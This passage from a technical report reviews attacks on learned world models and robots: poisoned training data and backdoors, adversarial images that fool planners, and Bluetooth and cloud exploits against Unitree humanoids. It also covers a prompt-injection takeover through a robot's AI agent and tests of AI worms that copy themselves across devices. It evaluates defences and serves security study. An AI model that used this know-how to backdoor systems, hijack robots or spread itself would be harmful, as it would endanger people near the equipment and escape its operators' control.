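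Adding generated data to a small set of real recordings can help a great deal. In *Grounded-Dreamer* (2026), it raised the success rate of trained policies from 0–20%, depending on the test, to 40–80%.

Liu and colleagues warn that the same method can spread a fault, because one poisoned generator can produce many poisoned recordings and so contaminate policies whose developers never handled the original bad data.

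Guo, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *When World Models Dream Wrong*, measured how much corrupted videos damage the systems that learn from them. They attacked two driving world models, DriveDreamer and DriveDreamer2, which generate video from road maps and boxes that mark vehicle positions. The attacker has full access to the model and makes small changes to these inputs while the model generates the video. The video still looks realistic, but a green light may turn red or a car may vanish.

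Guo and colleagues added 800 frames from 100 attacked videos to an object detector's training data. The detector's average precision was lower than with clean generated video, by 1.1 points for DriveDreamer videos (29.8 instead of 30.9) and by 1.3 points for DriveDreamer2 videos (30.4 instead of 31.7). Without any generated video, its average precision was 30.2, so adding the attacked DriveDreamer videos made the detector slightly worse.

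In a test of route planning, the average error rose 14%, from 0.29 to 0.33 metres, and the collision rate rose 27%, from 0.15% to 0.19%. The paper's abstract describes this as a loss of about 20%. Both increases are small in absolute terms, and the collisions were identified by comparing planned routes with recorded traffic, not by driving.

*Targeting World Models to Compromise Robot Learning Pipelines* (Rathbun, Agha and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack in which a company sells recordings of a robot working safely, after altering the images too slightly for anyone to see. A policy trained directly on these recordings would be safe, but when the customer's world model uses the images as a starting point for new data, it generates dangerous or useless examples.

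They completed the whole chain only in a simple simulated navigation task. After they altered 5% of the starting images, the resulting policy worked normally until a trigger appeared, then made the movement the attacker had chosen.

Rathbun and colleagues also tried to make the video model Cosmos-Predict 2.5 show a robot arm doing something dangerous, such as putting a metal fork on a plate for the microwave. Across nine objects, the attack succeeded in about 4% of attempts when the camera position was familiar to the model and the instructions were specific, and in about 42% when the position was unfamiliar and the instructions were vague. A supplier of recordings can choose the camera position, so a real attacker could exploit this weakness. But the generated videos were too poor to train a capable robot policy, and the researchers did not test more realistic training systems. The attack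 also requires full access to the world model.

### Which defences help

A digital signature shows who issued a file and whether anyone has changed it since. It would stop an outsider from swapping a model or adapter on its way to the customer, but not the attacks by Riaño and colleagues or Huang and colleagues, because the supplier itself issues the altered file and the signature would be valid.

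Provenance records do a similar job for data. They can show which sensor or model produced each entry, when, and which software handled it. If the thermometer signed each reading, anyone who rewrote the log afterwards would leave evidence. A provenance record cannot show that a reading was true, but an operator can use it to find what to delete once a sensor, supplier or generator turns out to be unreliable. For generated data, the record should also include the source images, since an uncorrupted model can produce bad data from altered images.

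Screening means checking the data itself for suspicious entries. Hu and colleagues compared incoming records with the predictions of a clean model. This caught some of the cruder alterations but missed most of the subtle ones.

Generated video needs to be checked separately, because the recordings used to produce it may look harmless. *Grounded-Dreamer* removes videos that show impossible movements or failed tasks before training begins, which improves the resulting policies. However, a video of a robot smoothly putting a fork in a microwave could pass this filter, because the action is physically possible. Rathbun and colleagues found existing safety filters unreliable or useless against their attack. Automated review can also miss distortions that people notice. In a study by Guo and colleagues, human raters judged 55% of the targeted DriveDreamer2 videos to be seriously distorted, while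 GPT-5 flagged only 30%, although newer models may do better.

Robust training is meant to limit the influence of bad data without identifying every bad entry. Hu and colleagues tested a method that repeatedly discards the records that fit worst. On the humanoid-walk task, the SWAAP attack did more harm with this defence than without it. The researchers suspect the method discarded clean records and kept altered ones.

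Retraining on clean data does not reliably remove a backdoor either. After moderate retraining, the walker in the study by Riaño and colleagues still scored 952 normally and 17 when the trigger appeared. Much stronger retraining removed most of the difference but lowered the normal score to 670. Huang and colleagues tried three other repair methods, and none fully removed their backdoor without harming normal performance.

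Physical tests are valuable because they do not depend on the suspect data. If an engineer checks the room model against records from the same altered log, the false coefficient of 2.9 will look correct. Turning the cooling off for one evening and measuring the temperature with a separate thermometer would disprove it. Tests on real equipment also reveal faults unrelated to an attack. In *DexTouch-WM* (2026), generated recordings resembled real ones, but their value for training varied with the policy and the task. The best policy trained on half real and half generated data scored 0.694 on a physical robot, compared with 0.731 with only real data.

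A physical test would probably reveal a loss as large as the one on dog-run. It could miss a 4% loss like the one on cheetah-run, and it would miss a backdoor unless the trigger appeared during the test. Testing with many unusual objects and scenes makes finding a trigger more likely, but nobody can try every possible one.

Rolling back to an earlier version of the model works well against poisoned local data, provided the operator kept a version from before the attack and also removes the altered records. If those records remain, the next round of fine-tuning will bring the fault back. If the backdoor was in the supplier's original file, every later version may contain it, and the operator will need a different model or a conventional controller that can take over.

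## Misleading a world model while it is running

An attacker can mislead an accurate world model by giving it false data about the current state. Suppose the room from the first section is 2 degrees too warm, but a forged reading puts it exactly on target, so the planner starts from d = 0. The model predicts that d will stay at 0 without cooling, so the planner leaves the cooling off. The real room loses a tenth of its excess warmth and is still 1.8 degrees too warm at the next step.

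If the next reading is genuine, it shows 1.8 instead of the 0 the model predicted, and the planner turns the cooling on. If the attacker keeps sending 0, each reading matches the model's prediction, and the room stays too warm until it cools on its own.

Unlike the attacks in the previous section, these need no access to training. Researchers carried them out in software by changing the data on its way to the model, rather than by placing something in front of a real camera.

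### A block in the wrong place

In *Spoofing the Latent State*, Bhosikar, Meng and colleagues (2026) gave a false starting point of this kind to a planner that works from camera images. The planner uses LeWorldModel, one of the two models in the backdoor experiments by Riaño and colleagues. Like the V-JEPA 2 robot, it plans towards a picture of the goal. In the main task, a simulated agent pushes a T-shaped block into a given position.

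The researchers first worked out the latent state the encoder would produce if the block lay 17 pixels to one side. They then searched for small changes to the real image that made the encoder produce almost the same latent state. No pixel changed by more than 4 steps on a brightness scale of 0 to 255, which is too little for a person to notice.

With clean images the planner succeeded in about 87% of attempts. When the researchers altered every camera image it planned from, success fell to 35%, even though the planner kept replanning. Altering only the goal picture, once, before the agent moved, reduced success to 32%. The second attack worked equally well on two of three other tasks:

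| Simulated task | Clean goal picture | Altered goal picture | Random noise, twice as strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a block | 87.0% | 32.3% | 87.7% |
| Moving between two rooms | 86.0% | 38.4% | 87.2% |
| Reaching with an arm | 61.2% | 29.6% | 60.4% |
| Moving a cube | 70.0% | 53.6% | 70.8% |

The noise column shows that poor image quality alone does not explain the planner's failures. The attack also steered the block toward a position the attacker chose. When Bhosikar and colleagues allowed changes of up to 8 brightness steps to the goal picture, the block ended nearer to that position than to the real goal in 65% of attempts.

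The attack did less damage to the cube task, although it shifted the latent state just as far. In 73% of those attempts the cube was already close enough to the goal at the start, so a false goal could do less damage. An attack on the latent state does serious damage only if the task depends on what the attacker has falsified.

The attacker needed the encoder's weights, which are public for LeWorldModel, and a way to produce an image of the false scene. An attacker without the weights might be able to use a similar model instead. Zhang and colleagues altered images to mislead one Dreamer-style agent and then showed them to three others on a simulated reaching task. The other agents fell short of the maximum score by about 55% to 77% on average, depending on which agent the researchers had used to prepare the images. All four agents came from the same family and had the same training budget,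 so the result is weak evidence about how well the attack would work on a model retrained on private data.

### How an error grows or fades

A planner looks several steps ahead, so the damage from a false start also depends on what the rollout does to it. Let e(k) be the gap between the predicted and the true state at step k. Let L be the most by which one step of the model can multiply a gap between two states, and let ε be the largest new error the model adds at each step. Then

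e(k+1) ≤ L e(k) + ε

*Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models* (2026) and *The SIGReg Objective as Variational Free Energy* (2026) derive limits of this form for latent world models. The limit levels off if L is below 1, grows by the same amount each step if L is 1, and grows exponentially if L is above 1. The table gives the largest possible error after ten steps without a new measurement.

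| L | False start of 2, otherwise perfect model | Correct start, new error of 0.1 per step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| 1 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1.1 | 5.19 | 1.59 |

The room belongs in the first row, because its excess warmth shrinks by a tenth at each step regardless of the thermometer reading. A robot balancing on two legs is more like the last row, because a small error in its estimated angle soon becomes a large error in its predicted position.

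In tests, world models also differ widely in how fast their errors grow over a rollout. *SmallWorlds* (2025) compared four world models on simple simulated tasks. MoSim was fairly accurate over a few steps, but its error then grew exponentially, while the other three models' errors rose much less. Good one-step accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a model will be accurate over a long plan. In *SkyJEPA* (2026), the position error of a latent world model for small drones grew by about 0.06 per step around the thirtieth step, compared with 0.14 for a model that predicted the drone's state directly.

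These tests measured ordinary errors. *Long-Horizon Textual World Modeling through Structured Reasoning* (2026) tested something closer to an attack by inserting an invented fact into the state of a text-based world model. The fact persisted when the model used each prediction as input to the next, but its effect weakened when the model reasoned its way to the later state without reusing its predictions.

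Planning can turn a small error into a bad decision, even without an attacker. The planner searches for the actions with the best predicted result, so it tends to choose poor actions that an error makes look good. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* warns that a planner may give a high value to a plan that could never succeed in reality. *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (2026) reports that two common planning methods can produce plans that act as adversarial inputs to published latent world models, and that the models cannot detect this.

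### When genuine readings return

A genuine measurement can correct a false state, but some models, including those in Dreamer-style agents, also carry forward information from earlier observations. An altered image can therefore affect these agents' later decisions even after the attack ends. Zhang and colleagues tested this effect by altering only some of the images in each attempt. They averaged the agents' scores, which had a maximum of 1, over attacks of different strengths, including no attack.

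One type of attack was meant to make the latent state inferred from the image disagree with the one predicted from the past. The original Dreamer agent scored 0.585 when the attack altered every image, 0.803 when it altered every second image and 0.950 when it altered every fourth. Three unaltered images in a row were enough to undo most of the harm.

Timing also affected the score. Altering the first half of an attempt reduced it to 0.748, while altering the second half reduced it to 0.802. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to false information that stays in the agent's memory. Another possible explanation is that a simulated walker that falls over early has to get up again, even if its latent state is correct by then.

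Parmar proposes a ratio that isolates the effect of memory:

A(k) = E_memory(k) / E_fresh(k)

Parmar calls an attack "trajectory-persistent" if the ratio of two errors stays well above 1 after the first step. The numerator is the average error in the world model's latent state k steps after an attacker alters a single observation. The denominator is the error in a model without memory when the attacker makes an equally large change to its current observation.

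For a recurrent network, which carries a memory from step to step, the ratio was 2.26 at the first step, 1.01 at the second and 0.021 at the fifth, so the attack did not meet Parmar's own definition of persistence. Parmar argues that the early steps are still the important ones, because planners rely on them to estimate rewards.

The ratio for a second network, a stand-in for models like Dreamer that include random variation in the latent state, started at only 0.65. But it faded more slowly and was still between 0.02 and 0.08 around the fifteenth step, long after the first network's ratio had dropped to almost nothing. The contrast shows that memory does not always magnify an attack, and that a ranking of two designs could depend on how far ahead the planner looks.

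The experiment is too small to settle how real systems behave. Parmar ran 200 trials on a toy network with 32 input numbers and randomly chosen weights. The single altered observation changed the total reward over 30 steps from −0.5056 to −0.5065. Parmar also tested a debugging version of DreamerV3 with artificial images. Its first-step ratio was 0.026 according to the paper's text and 0.0087 according to its figure, both far below 1.

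### Changing which future wins

TRAP, the attack by Duan and colleagues, uses a small patch in the camera image to change how the planner ranks possible futures. The researchers ran rollouts from a few recorded scenes, with and without the patch, and marked the points that scored highest without it. They adjusted the patch to lower those scores in particular, with extra terms to stop any score from rising or from falling further than necessary. The patch works across different scenes. This report classes it as an adversarial input because the attack doesn't alter the model or its training data, although Duan and colleagues call it a backdoor.

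The table shows how far each patch reduced the average return. A negative figure means that the return rose slightly.

| Model | Simulated task | Random patch | TRAP patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | dog-run | −0.3% | 9.8% |
| DreamerV3 | walker-walk | −0.2% | 18.5% |
| DreamerV3 | cheetah-run | −0.4% | 22.8% |
| DreamerV3 | humanoid-walk | 3.1% | 69.8% |
| TD-MPC2 | walker-walk | 1.9% | 92.4% |
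| TD-MPC2 | cheetah-run | 9.3% | 98.4% |
| TD-MPC2 | hopper-hop | 51.2% | 99.8% |

On the two tasks both models attempted, TD-MPC2 lost far more performance than DreamerV3. That fits the idea that a planner that compares rollouts at every step is more vulnerable to false rankings than an actor that has finished training. But the models also differ in many other ways, so the experiment cannot show that the planner caused the difference.

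On three Atari games, TRAP did little more damage than a random patch, which alone cut DreamerV3's score by 90% to 97%. Those agents seem to fail whenever something covers part of the screen. The paper reports "attack success rates" of 100% on most tasks, but it counts an attempt as a success if the return falls at all. Random patches that did not lower the average return still had success rates of 44% to 50% on several tasks, about what chance alone would produce.

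### Right picture, wrong movement

Some newer robot systems, called world-action models, learn to predict the future and choose actions in the same network. In *BadWAM*, Li, Yang and Wang (2026) attacked three of these models without using their weights. Each time the simulated robot made a new plan, the attacker tried 16 slightly altered versions of the camera data and kept the one that changed the robot's actions most.

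The attack reduced one model's success rate from 96.5% to 43.1% on LIBERO, a set of 40 simulated tasks for robot arms. The other two models' rates fell from about 98% to 61.5% and 66.1%. The attack was much weaker on a second set of tasks, RoboTwin, where the first model's rate fell only from 92.1% to 84.4%.

The largest fall is the least relevant to world models, because the model affected does not predict futures while running. It learned from video prediction during training but maps images directly to actions in operation, so it behaves as a policy by Wang and colleagues' test. The other two models do predict futures while running, but random noise of the same strength reduced their success to 71.0% and 75.2%. The deliberate attack therefore accounts for only about 10 percentage points of each fall, and general sensitivity to poor images accounts for the rest.

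Li and colleagues assume an attacker who can intercept the camera data and replace it before it reaches the model. They do not claim that a printed pattern would have the same effect, and they did not try the attack on a physical robot. The attack may also be too slow for a moving robot, although a simulator can be paused while the changes are computed. Their unoptimised program took 2.6 to 29 seconds per plan on one of the models, depending on how many versions it tried. An attacker could prepare the changes on a related model instead, which was only 2 to 5 percentage points less effective, but would still have to compute them for each new image.

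In a second version of the attack, the robot's actions went wrong while its predicted future changed slightly less. A plausible predicted future therefore does not prove that the action is safe.

### What the defences achieve

Adversarial training trains a model on inputs altered to mislead it. In Parmar's toy network, it lowered the first-step ratio from 2.26 to 0.92, a reduction of 59.5%. It requires searching for harmful alterations during training, which takes a lot of computation for a large model. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025) trains world models on the small changes to latent states and actions that most increase their prediction error, but it aims to improve planning, which does not necessarily make a model harder to attack. Bhosikar, Duan, Li and their colleagues did not test adversarial training against their attacks, so its value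 for a full-size world model is still unknown.

Filtering the images requires fewer resources. Duan and colleagues found that median filtering and JPEG compression weakened TRAP moderately, and that blurring reduced the loss of return more clearly. Using fewer colour levels hardly helped, and no filter stopped the attack. When Zhang and colleagues let the attacker take the filter into account, much of the benefit disappeared. Filters can also remove details the robot needs. They helped least in a task where the agent has to balance a thin pole, which blurring makes harder to see.

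A second thermometer in the room would expose the forged reading at once, because it would show 2 while the first showed 0. Liu and colleagues recommend comparing cameras, laser scanners, position sensors and maps in the same way, but they report no measurements of how well this works for world models. An operator would have to buy the extra hardware and decide what to do when sensors disagree. Two conflicting readings don't show which thermometer is wrong, and an intruder on the network that carries both may be able to forge both. Extra sensors also wouldn't reveal an altered goal picture, because the goal is an instruction, which sensors can't measure. Bhosikar and colleagues suggest checking the goal picture against the first camera image, but they have not tested the idea.

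Uncertainty estimates are meant to show when a prediction deserves less trust. One method trains several models on the same task and treats disagreement between their predictions as a warning. Each added model requires more computing. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) describes five models as too few for long rollouts and uses 100, running them in parallel to make this practical. Disagreement is a good sign of an unfamiliar situation, but it can miss carefully forged sensor readings that resemble normal ones. If forged readings showed a room at its target temperature, every model would predict that it needed no cooling.

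Another method compares each prediction with the next sensor reading. LeWorldModel has a monitor of this kind, and Bhosikar and colleagues measured how well it detects their attack. With the alarm set to go off for 5% of clean clips, the monitor caught every clip that contained a single false image, but only 42% to 59% of clips in which the attacker had altered all the images consistently. It could not catch an altered goal picture, because the model never predicts the goal. False alarms are also a serious problem, since a plant that checked one clip a minute at this setting would get about 72 of them a day.

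Liu and colleagues advise a system to slow down, replan, take more measurements or call a person when its uncertainty is high. This limits the harm from a false prediction, but it also gives an attacker a way to stop the equipment by causing alarms on purpose. Where stopping is dangerous, the operator needs a fallback that doesn't rely on the same sensors. (A later section covers safety filters, which can enforce fixed limits whatever the model predicts.)

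Frequent replanning limits how long an error can grow before a new measurement corrects it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* cites the growth of errors as a reason many practical methods use short rollouts. In tests, replanning helped a lot when the attacker could interfere only occasionally (the Dreamer agent scored 0.950 with every fourth image altered), but little when the attacker controlled every image, as in the block-pushing test. Replanning also takes time, and at V-JEPA 2's 16 seconds per action, a robot could not react fast enough to catch a falling object. Shorter rollouts may also miss dangers further ahead.

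## Robots

World models have been used to control real robots, but most of the published evidence comes from laboratories and simulators. The best-documented attacks on commercial robots exploit Bluetooth, cloud accounts and other ordinary connections. An attacker who takes over a robot this way can bypass or replace its world model, or watch through its cameras.

### How far working robots use world models

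A robot may have learned its skills from a world model without having one on board. Developers can use the model to generate training data and then install only the finished policy, as in Grounded-Dreamer. Such a robot produces no rollouts for an intruder to corrupt, but its policy may have learned faults from the generated data.

V-JEPA 2 makes its predictions while a robot arm is working. It has controlled real arms only in small laboratory trials, and its planning would be too slow for most warehouse work.

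NVIDIA's Cosmos 3 could serve either purpose, but a developer could also run it as a policy that never predicts the effects of the robot's movements. Of the three world-action models that Li and colleagues attacked in simulation, one makes no predictions while running. A model's label therefore doesn't show whether the robot using it relies on predicted futures.

Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson, who are founding a lab to research the safety of AI in robots, mention world-action models only as one of several newer designs. They note that models trained on large and varied robot data still fail at unfamiliar handling tasks, though recent models do better.

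Humanoid robots are already in commercial use. *Hacking Embodied AI* (2026), a report by Recorded Future, a company that sells security intelligence, lists several examples. BMW credits a humanoid called Figure 02 with helping to build more than 30,000 cars. The logistics company GXO and the robot maker Agility Robotics call their 2024 partnership the first formal commercial deployment of humanoids. The report doesn't identify a world model in any of these robots, so the examples aren't evidence that world models are in use outside the laboratory.

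### From a wireless connection to a motor

*Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* (Paganini, 2026) describes how the security researcher Olivier Laflamme wirelessly took full control of a Unitree G1, a humanoid robot that costs about $20,000.

The attack began with the Bluetooth connection that an owner normally uses to tell a new robot which Wi-Fi network to join. The G1 responded to devices it had never paired with and would send them an encrypted copy of its own key. Only Unitree's cloud service could decrypt the key, and it did so whenever the companion app requested it. But the service never checked that the requesting account belonged to the robot's owner, so an attacker could use any free account.

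With the key, Laflamme could make the robot join a different Wi-Fi network. A memory error in the robot's Bluetooth software then gave Laflamme root access, or unrestricted control, over one of its computers. According to The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE*, this computer controls the robot's locomotion.

Laflamme also found a way into the robot through its middleware, the software that passes messages between its programs. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-76639* (2026), an entry in the vulnerability database of Spain's national cybersecurity institute, describes how an attacker on a nearby network could gain root access by sending control messages without logging in.

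From there, according to Laflamme, an attacker could replace the robot's AI models, tamper with its movement software or switch off collision detection. The G1 weighs about 90 pounds (41 kg), so a collision could injure someone.

If the G1 planned with a world model, the model would sit between the middleware and the motor controllers. An intruder with root access could bypass the model and send movement commands directly, or install a harmful version that would keep working after the owner changed the Wi-Fi password. In tests by Hu and colleagues, installing a harmful model directly did much more damage to a simulated humanoid than altering its training records.

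### UniPwn and later flaws

An earlier flaw in the same company's robots, known as UniPwn, became public on 20 September 2025. IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* reports that Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre found it in the four-legged Go2 and B2 and the humanoid G1 and H1. The robots' Bluetooth setup relied on built-in encryption keys that Makris had already published. Anyone within radio range who had the keys could pass the login check and send a command disguised as Wi-Fi details, and the robot would run the command with root access.

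UniPwn did not depend on a world model or any other AI, so it would have worked just as well on a robot that followed fixed rules.

Makris and Finisterre call the flaw "wormable" because an infected robot could search for others within Bluetooth range and infect them without human help. Their published proof of concept only restarted a robot. TechRadar's *Calm down everyone* cautions that real spread would depend on how owners configure, update and use their robots. An infection keeps growing only if each infected robot infects more than one other on average. If 20 robots come within range of an infected one but 19 are patched or have Bluetooth off, it can infect only the remaining one.

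The discoverers first contacted Unitree in May 2025, and the company stopped replying in July. On 29 September, nine days after the disclosure, Unitree announced that it had completed most of the fixes and would send them out soon. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-35027* lists version 1.4.4 of the humanoids' software and version 1.1.8 of the four-legged robots' software as affected but does not confirm a fix.

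Researchers have since found several other ways into Unitree robots. NIST's *CVE-2026-27509* (2026) covers missing login checks in the Go2's middleware. NIST's *CVE-2026-1442* (2026) covers a flaw that let an outsider undo the encryption protecting software updates. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-76640* (2026) covers Laflamme's Bluetooth attack. The table compares these flaws with UniPwn.

| Flaw | Robots | What the attacker needs first | What the attacker gains | State of the fix |
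|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniPwn, September 2025 | Go2, B2, G1, H1 | A position within Bluetooth range | Root access | Unitree reported most fixes complete |
| Middleware, early 2026 | Go2 | Access to a nearby network | Root access that survives a restart | Not stated |
| Update encryption, February 2026 | All Unitree models then on sale | A way to deliver an altered update | Robots that trust the altered software | Not stated |
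| Bluetooth and cloud, August 2026 | G1 | A position within Bluetooth range and the robot's key | Root access | Cloud part fixed, no confirmed fix on the robot |
| Middleware, August 2026 | G1 | Access to a nearby network | Root access | No confirmed fix |

Unitree fixed the cloud part of Laflamme's Bluetooth attack about two months after the report, so strangers can no longer get a robot's key from the cloud. It paid $5,000 for the two findings. However, The Hacker News reports that owners could still recover their own robots' keys in late August, so an insider with the right account might still manage the attack. Laflamme tried it on only two robots in one room, which is too few to show how far it would spread through a warehouse.

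In the conference talk *Skynet Starter Kit*, Qu, Xu and Xiao describe how a flaw in Unitree's cloud management let them control any internet-connected G1 robot without being near it. They also gained root access by feeding malicious instructions to the robot's onboard AI agent. This second attack exploited how the agent follows instructions. Corrupting a world model's predictions would require a different attack.

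Researchers carried out all these attacks on Unitree robots as demonstrations. Recorded Future also mentions a malicious intrusion, in which a remote hacker used Ecovacs robot vacuums to shout obscenities and racial slurs at their owners. The company expects a major physical incident involving a hacked robot within the next decade, but it sells security services and so has a commercial interest in such forecasts.

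### One model for a whole fleet

Running the same software on every robot lets a company repair them all with one update, but it also lets an attacker who controls the update damage them all. In *Averting a Robot Catastrophe*, a paper from the research organisation RAND, Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues (2025) warn that one update or shared flaw could turn millions of robots against the people around them. Their worst scenarios assume AI that can do any intellectual task a human can. For most present uses, they expect the benefits to outweigh the risks, which they think existing security practices could control if owners apply them properly.

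Because of the update flaw in the table, the robots would accept altered software, but NIST knew of no public method for inserting it without the owner's knowledge. An attacker would still need to get the software onto the robots, for example by breaking into the supplier's update service or tricking owners into installing it.

World models give attackers another route if the robots learn from shared records. If 100 robots each supply 1% of the data for a common model, an attacker who rewrites all the data from one robot alters 1% of the total. Shuai and colleagues altered 5% of the training clips in their attack on a driving model, which in this example would mean rewriting all the data from five robots. Pooling therefore dilutes false data from a single robot. But the pooled data is probably stored on one server, and someone who breaks into that server can alter any share of it without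 access to a robot. The next update then spreads the fault to all 100 robots.

Reversing a bad update may be slow. Alt and colleagues point out that shutting down or reconfiguring a fleet can require visits to many warehouses, hospitals and homes. A permanent network connection would avoid the visits, but it would also give attackers a way in and raise privacy concerns. Operators can limit the damage by updating a few robots first and watching them before updating the rest. This works well for faults that appear quickly but would probably miss a backdoor.

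### What the AI worm tests covered

In October 2026, several news outlets reported on "AI worms", malicious programs that copy themselves from device to device and use an AI model to work out how to enter each one. Tom's Guide's *A cyber compromise could potentially translate into unsafe physical behavior* discussed the threat to cars and drones. The main research behind the coverage was *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026), a report from the AI company Anthropic that describes tests on cheap internet-connected devices such as TV boxes. The results are not evidence that a worm can enter a car or steer a drone.

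*A language model on the computer that runs my lights* (Saxton, 2026) describes a test of whether a useful model could run on such weak hardware. Researchers linked 15 TV boxes costing about $55 each and ran a model with 26 billion parameters across them. It produced 0.39 tokens (word fragments) per second, so an answer of 130 tokens, roughly 100 English words, would take about five and a half minutes. This is far too slow to control a moving robot, but a worm can operate with such delays.

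In another test, which measured spread, a larger model, GLM-5.2, reached all eight emulated Android devices in four of five trials. The researchers had left a maintenance connection on the devices open without a password, so they treat the result as an upper bound. Reuters' *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026) also notes that the tests left out some security steps. Models with 30 billion parameters or fewer could complete many of the steps separately but made mistakes when combining them. Zhou and Freeman projected that small models would catch up with GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their past rate.

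Other researchers had presented a working AI worm in June. They built it in an isolated virtual environment, according to Mogensen (2026) in *Scientists just built a powerful AI computer worm*.

The research still matters for robots, because a robot is also a computer on a network. A worm that used UniPwn could spread only to robots with that flaw, but Zhou and Freeman expect an AI worm to be able to figure out how unfamiliar devices work on its own. To cause physical harm, the worm would still have to get from the first computer it entered to the software that controls the motors.

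### A warehouse robot retrained on altered logs

Consider a hypothetical warehouse where wheeled robots carry crates of glass jars. Each robot's planner uses a world model to choose the fastest speed at which the crate should stay on board. The tightest turn has a radius r of 1 metre, and a robot that takes it at speed v pushes the crate sideways with an acceleration of

a = v² / r

A crate falls if the robot's acceleration in a turn exceeds 2 metres per second squared. The model has to learn this limit from records of earlier turns. A contractor with access to the log server changes the records of crates that fell in turns taken at 1.5 metres per second to show that they arrived safely. The company then retrains the model on these logs.

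| Speed (m/s) | Sideways acceleration (m/s²) | What really happens | Prediction before retraining | Prediction after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.00 | Crate stays on | Stays on | Stays on |
| 1.5 | 2.25 | Crate falls | Falls | Stays on |
| 2.0 | 4.00 | Crate falls | Falls | Falls |

The planner used to choose a speed of 1.0 and now chooses 1.5. A fixed speed limit of 2.0 on the robots would not prevent this, because 1.5 is below the limit.

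The usual protections for people would still do their job. A fence keeps staff away from the falling glass. If a robot has an arm that brushes against a worker, a force limit reduces the injury. An emergency stop lets someone halt the robots after the first crash, provided that the button does not rely on the software that the attacker has changed. (Stopping a humanoid is harder, because it may fall over when it loses power.)

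These protections still work because the contractor had access only to the logs. An intruder with root access, like Laflamme's on the G1, might also switch off any collision check that runs on the robot's own computer. A fence or a separately wired stop button would still work.

None of this prevents the jars from breaking. If 20 robots receive the new model overnight and each takes the turn ten times an hour, they could drop 200 crates in the first hour. If the company updated one robot first, it would lose at most ten crates in that hour, and the falls would show from the first turn that the model's predictions were wrong.

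The company would then have to stop using the new model, find the altered records and restore an older version. If it couldn't tell which versions were sound, it might have to withdraw the whole fleet, which would be enough for an attacker who wants to interrupt deliveries. Recorded Future advises companies to plan how to remove their robots in an emergency and to work out in advance what the downtime would cost. In its fictional example, a factory that withdraws 100 hacked robots loses weeks of production.

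Altering logs would not let the contractor spy through the robots' cameras, but controlling a robot or its cloud account might. Robots can also leak data without being hacked. Recorded Future cites researchers who found that the G1 sent sensor and status data to outside servers every 300 seconds without the operator's knowledge, possibly including sound, video and maps of its surroundings. Fences, force limits and stop buttons do not prevent this, because the robot moves normally while it sends the data. The company would have to restrict the robots' network connections and check what they send.

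Some injuries could also occur despite the protections. Alt and colleagues argue that existing safety standards cover immediate harm on impact but not harm that follows later from a robot's action, such as handing a knife to a toddler. In the warehouse, a robot with a faulty model might leave a heavy crate too close to the edge of a high shelf while staying within its force limit. The crate could fall hours later, when the robots have stopped and staff are working in the aisle.

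## Building management systems

A building management system already runs the fans, pumps and valves, so a learned building model that controls it can have physical effects without any new machinery. Researchers have tested such models almost entirely in simulators. The equipment the models would control is often decades old, and much of it acts on a command without checking who sent it.

### From a prediction to a valve

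Walls, furniture and water pipes store heat, so a command may take several steps to affect the air temperature. *Improving Building Energy Efficiency with an Indoor Environmental World Model* (Yang, Sun et al., 2026) handles this delay with a model trained on temperatures, weather, past commands and the number of people in each room. The model predicts what will happen over the next few steps if the equipment keeps its present settings. A second network then scores each possible change against changing nothing, which avoids a separate rollout for every option. The simulated office has seven fans with four settings each, or 16,384 combinations at every step.

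Ruiz de Vargas, Raisch and colleagues (2026), in *Counter-Dyna*, gave their model less to predict. Heating a building cannot change the weather or the price of electricity, so they took both from past records and trained the model to predict only the room temperature. A separate formula estimates the reward, which falls as energy costs rise. It gives 0 when the heat pump is off, and otherwise

b0 + b1 a + b2 p + b3 a p

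where a is the heat pump's setting, p is the electricity price and the four b's are numbers fitted to past data. Someone who forged the prices could change which actions look cheap while every temperature prediction stayed correct.

Neither model predicts air quality, but a model could do so from the number of people and the flow of fresh air. Once a room has settled, its carbon dioxide level is

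indoor level = outdoor level + G / Q

where G is the carbon dioxide that people breathe out and Q is the fresh air supply. Ten seated people breathe out about 0.05 litres per second. With 100 litres of fresh air per second, the room settles at 500 parts per million above the outdoor level of about 420. Suppose a forged count shows two people, and the controller cuts the fresh air to 20 litres per second. The level then climbs towards 2,900. That is very stuffy, though still below the common workplace limit of 5,000.

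In the competition described in *The Smart Buildings Challenge* (Goldfeder, Rai and colleagues, 2026), a controller can switch each air handler on or off and set its air temperature, duct pressure and share of recirculated air. In each zone, it sets the damper that controls airflow and the valve that controls reheating. It also sets the hot water's temperature and pump pressure. Yang and colleagues' controller, in a simulated data centre, acted less directly. It chose only target temperatures, and conventional controls adjusted the cooling coils to meet them.

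The competition's simulator keeps every damper at least 10% open and limits recirculation to 70%, whatever the controller commands. Limits like these would reduce the harm from a forged head count, but they have gaps. The minimum duct pressure applies only while an air handler is running, and the comfort score measures temperature but not air quality.

### What the trials have shown

In *ReeM*, Deng, Liu and colleagues (2025) report the only trial here in a real building. They predicted a room's temperature by combining models they had already built for other rooms, and used the predictions to run the heating.

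| Study | Data | Where it ran | Result | Use of the learned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues, November 2026 | Simulated operation of an office in Hebei, China, calibrated with real records | Simulators of the office and a Chicago data centre | 11.2% less energy than the best rival in the office | Closed loop |
| Goldfeder and colleagues, October 2026 | Six simulated buildings for training, six unseen ones for scoring | Simulator, with live trials at four sites planned | None yet (final deadline 15 January 2027) | Entrants decide whether to use one |
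| Ruiz de Vargas and colleagues, May 2026 | 5 or 10 weeks of simulated operation | Simulator of one building with a heat pump | 5.3% to 17.0% lower cost than a controller trained without a model on equal data | Trains the controller, which then runs without it |
| Deng and colleagues, February 2025 | Four months of records from 65 university rooms | Two real rooms in Osaka | Temperature in range, power use slightly lower than with a custom model | Closed loop |

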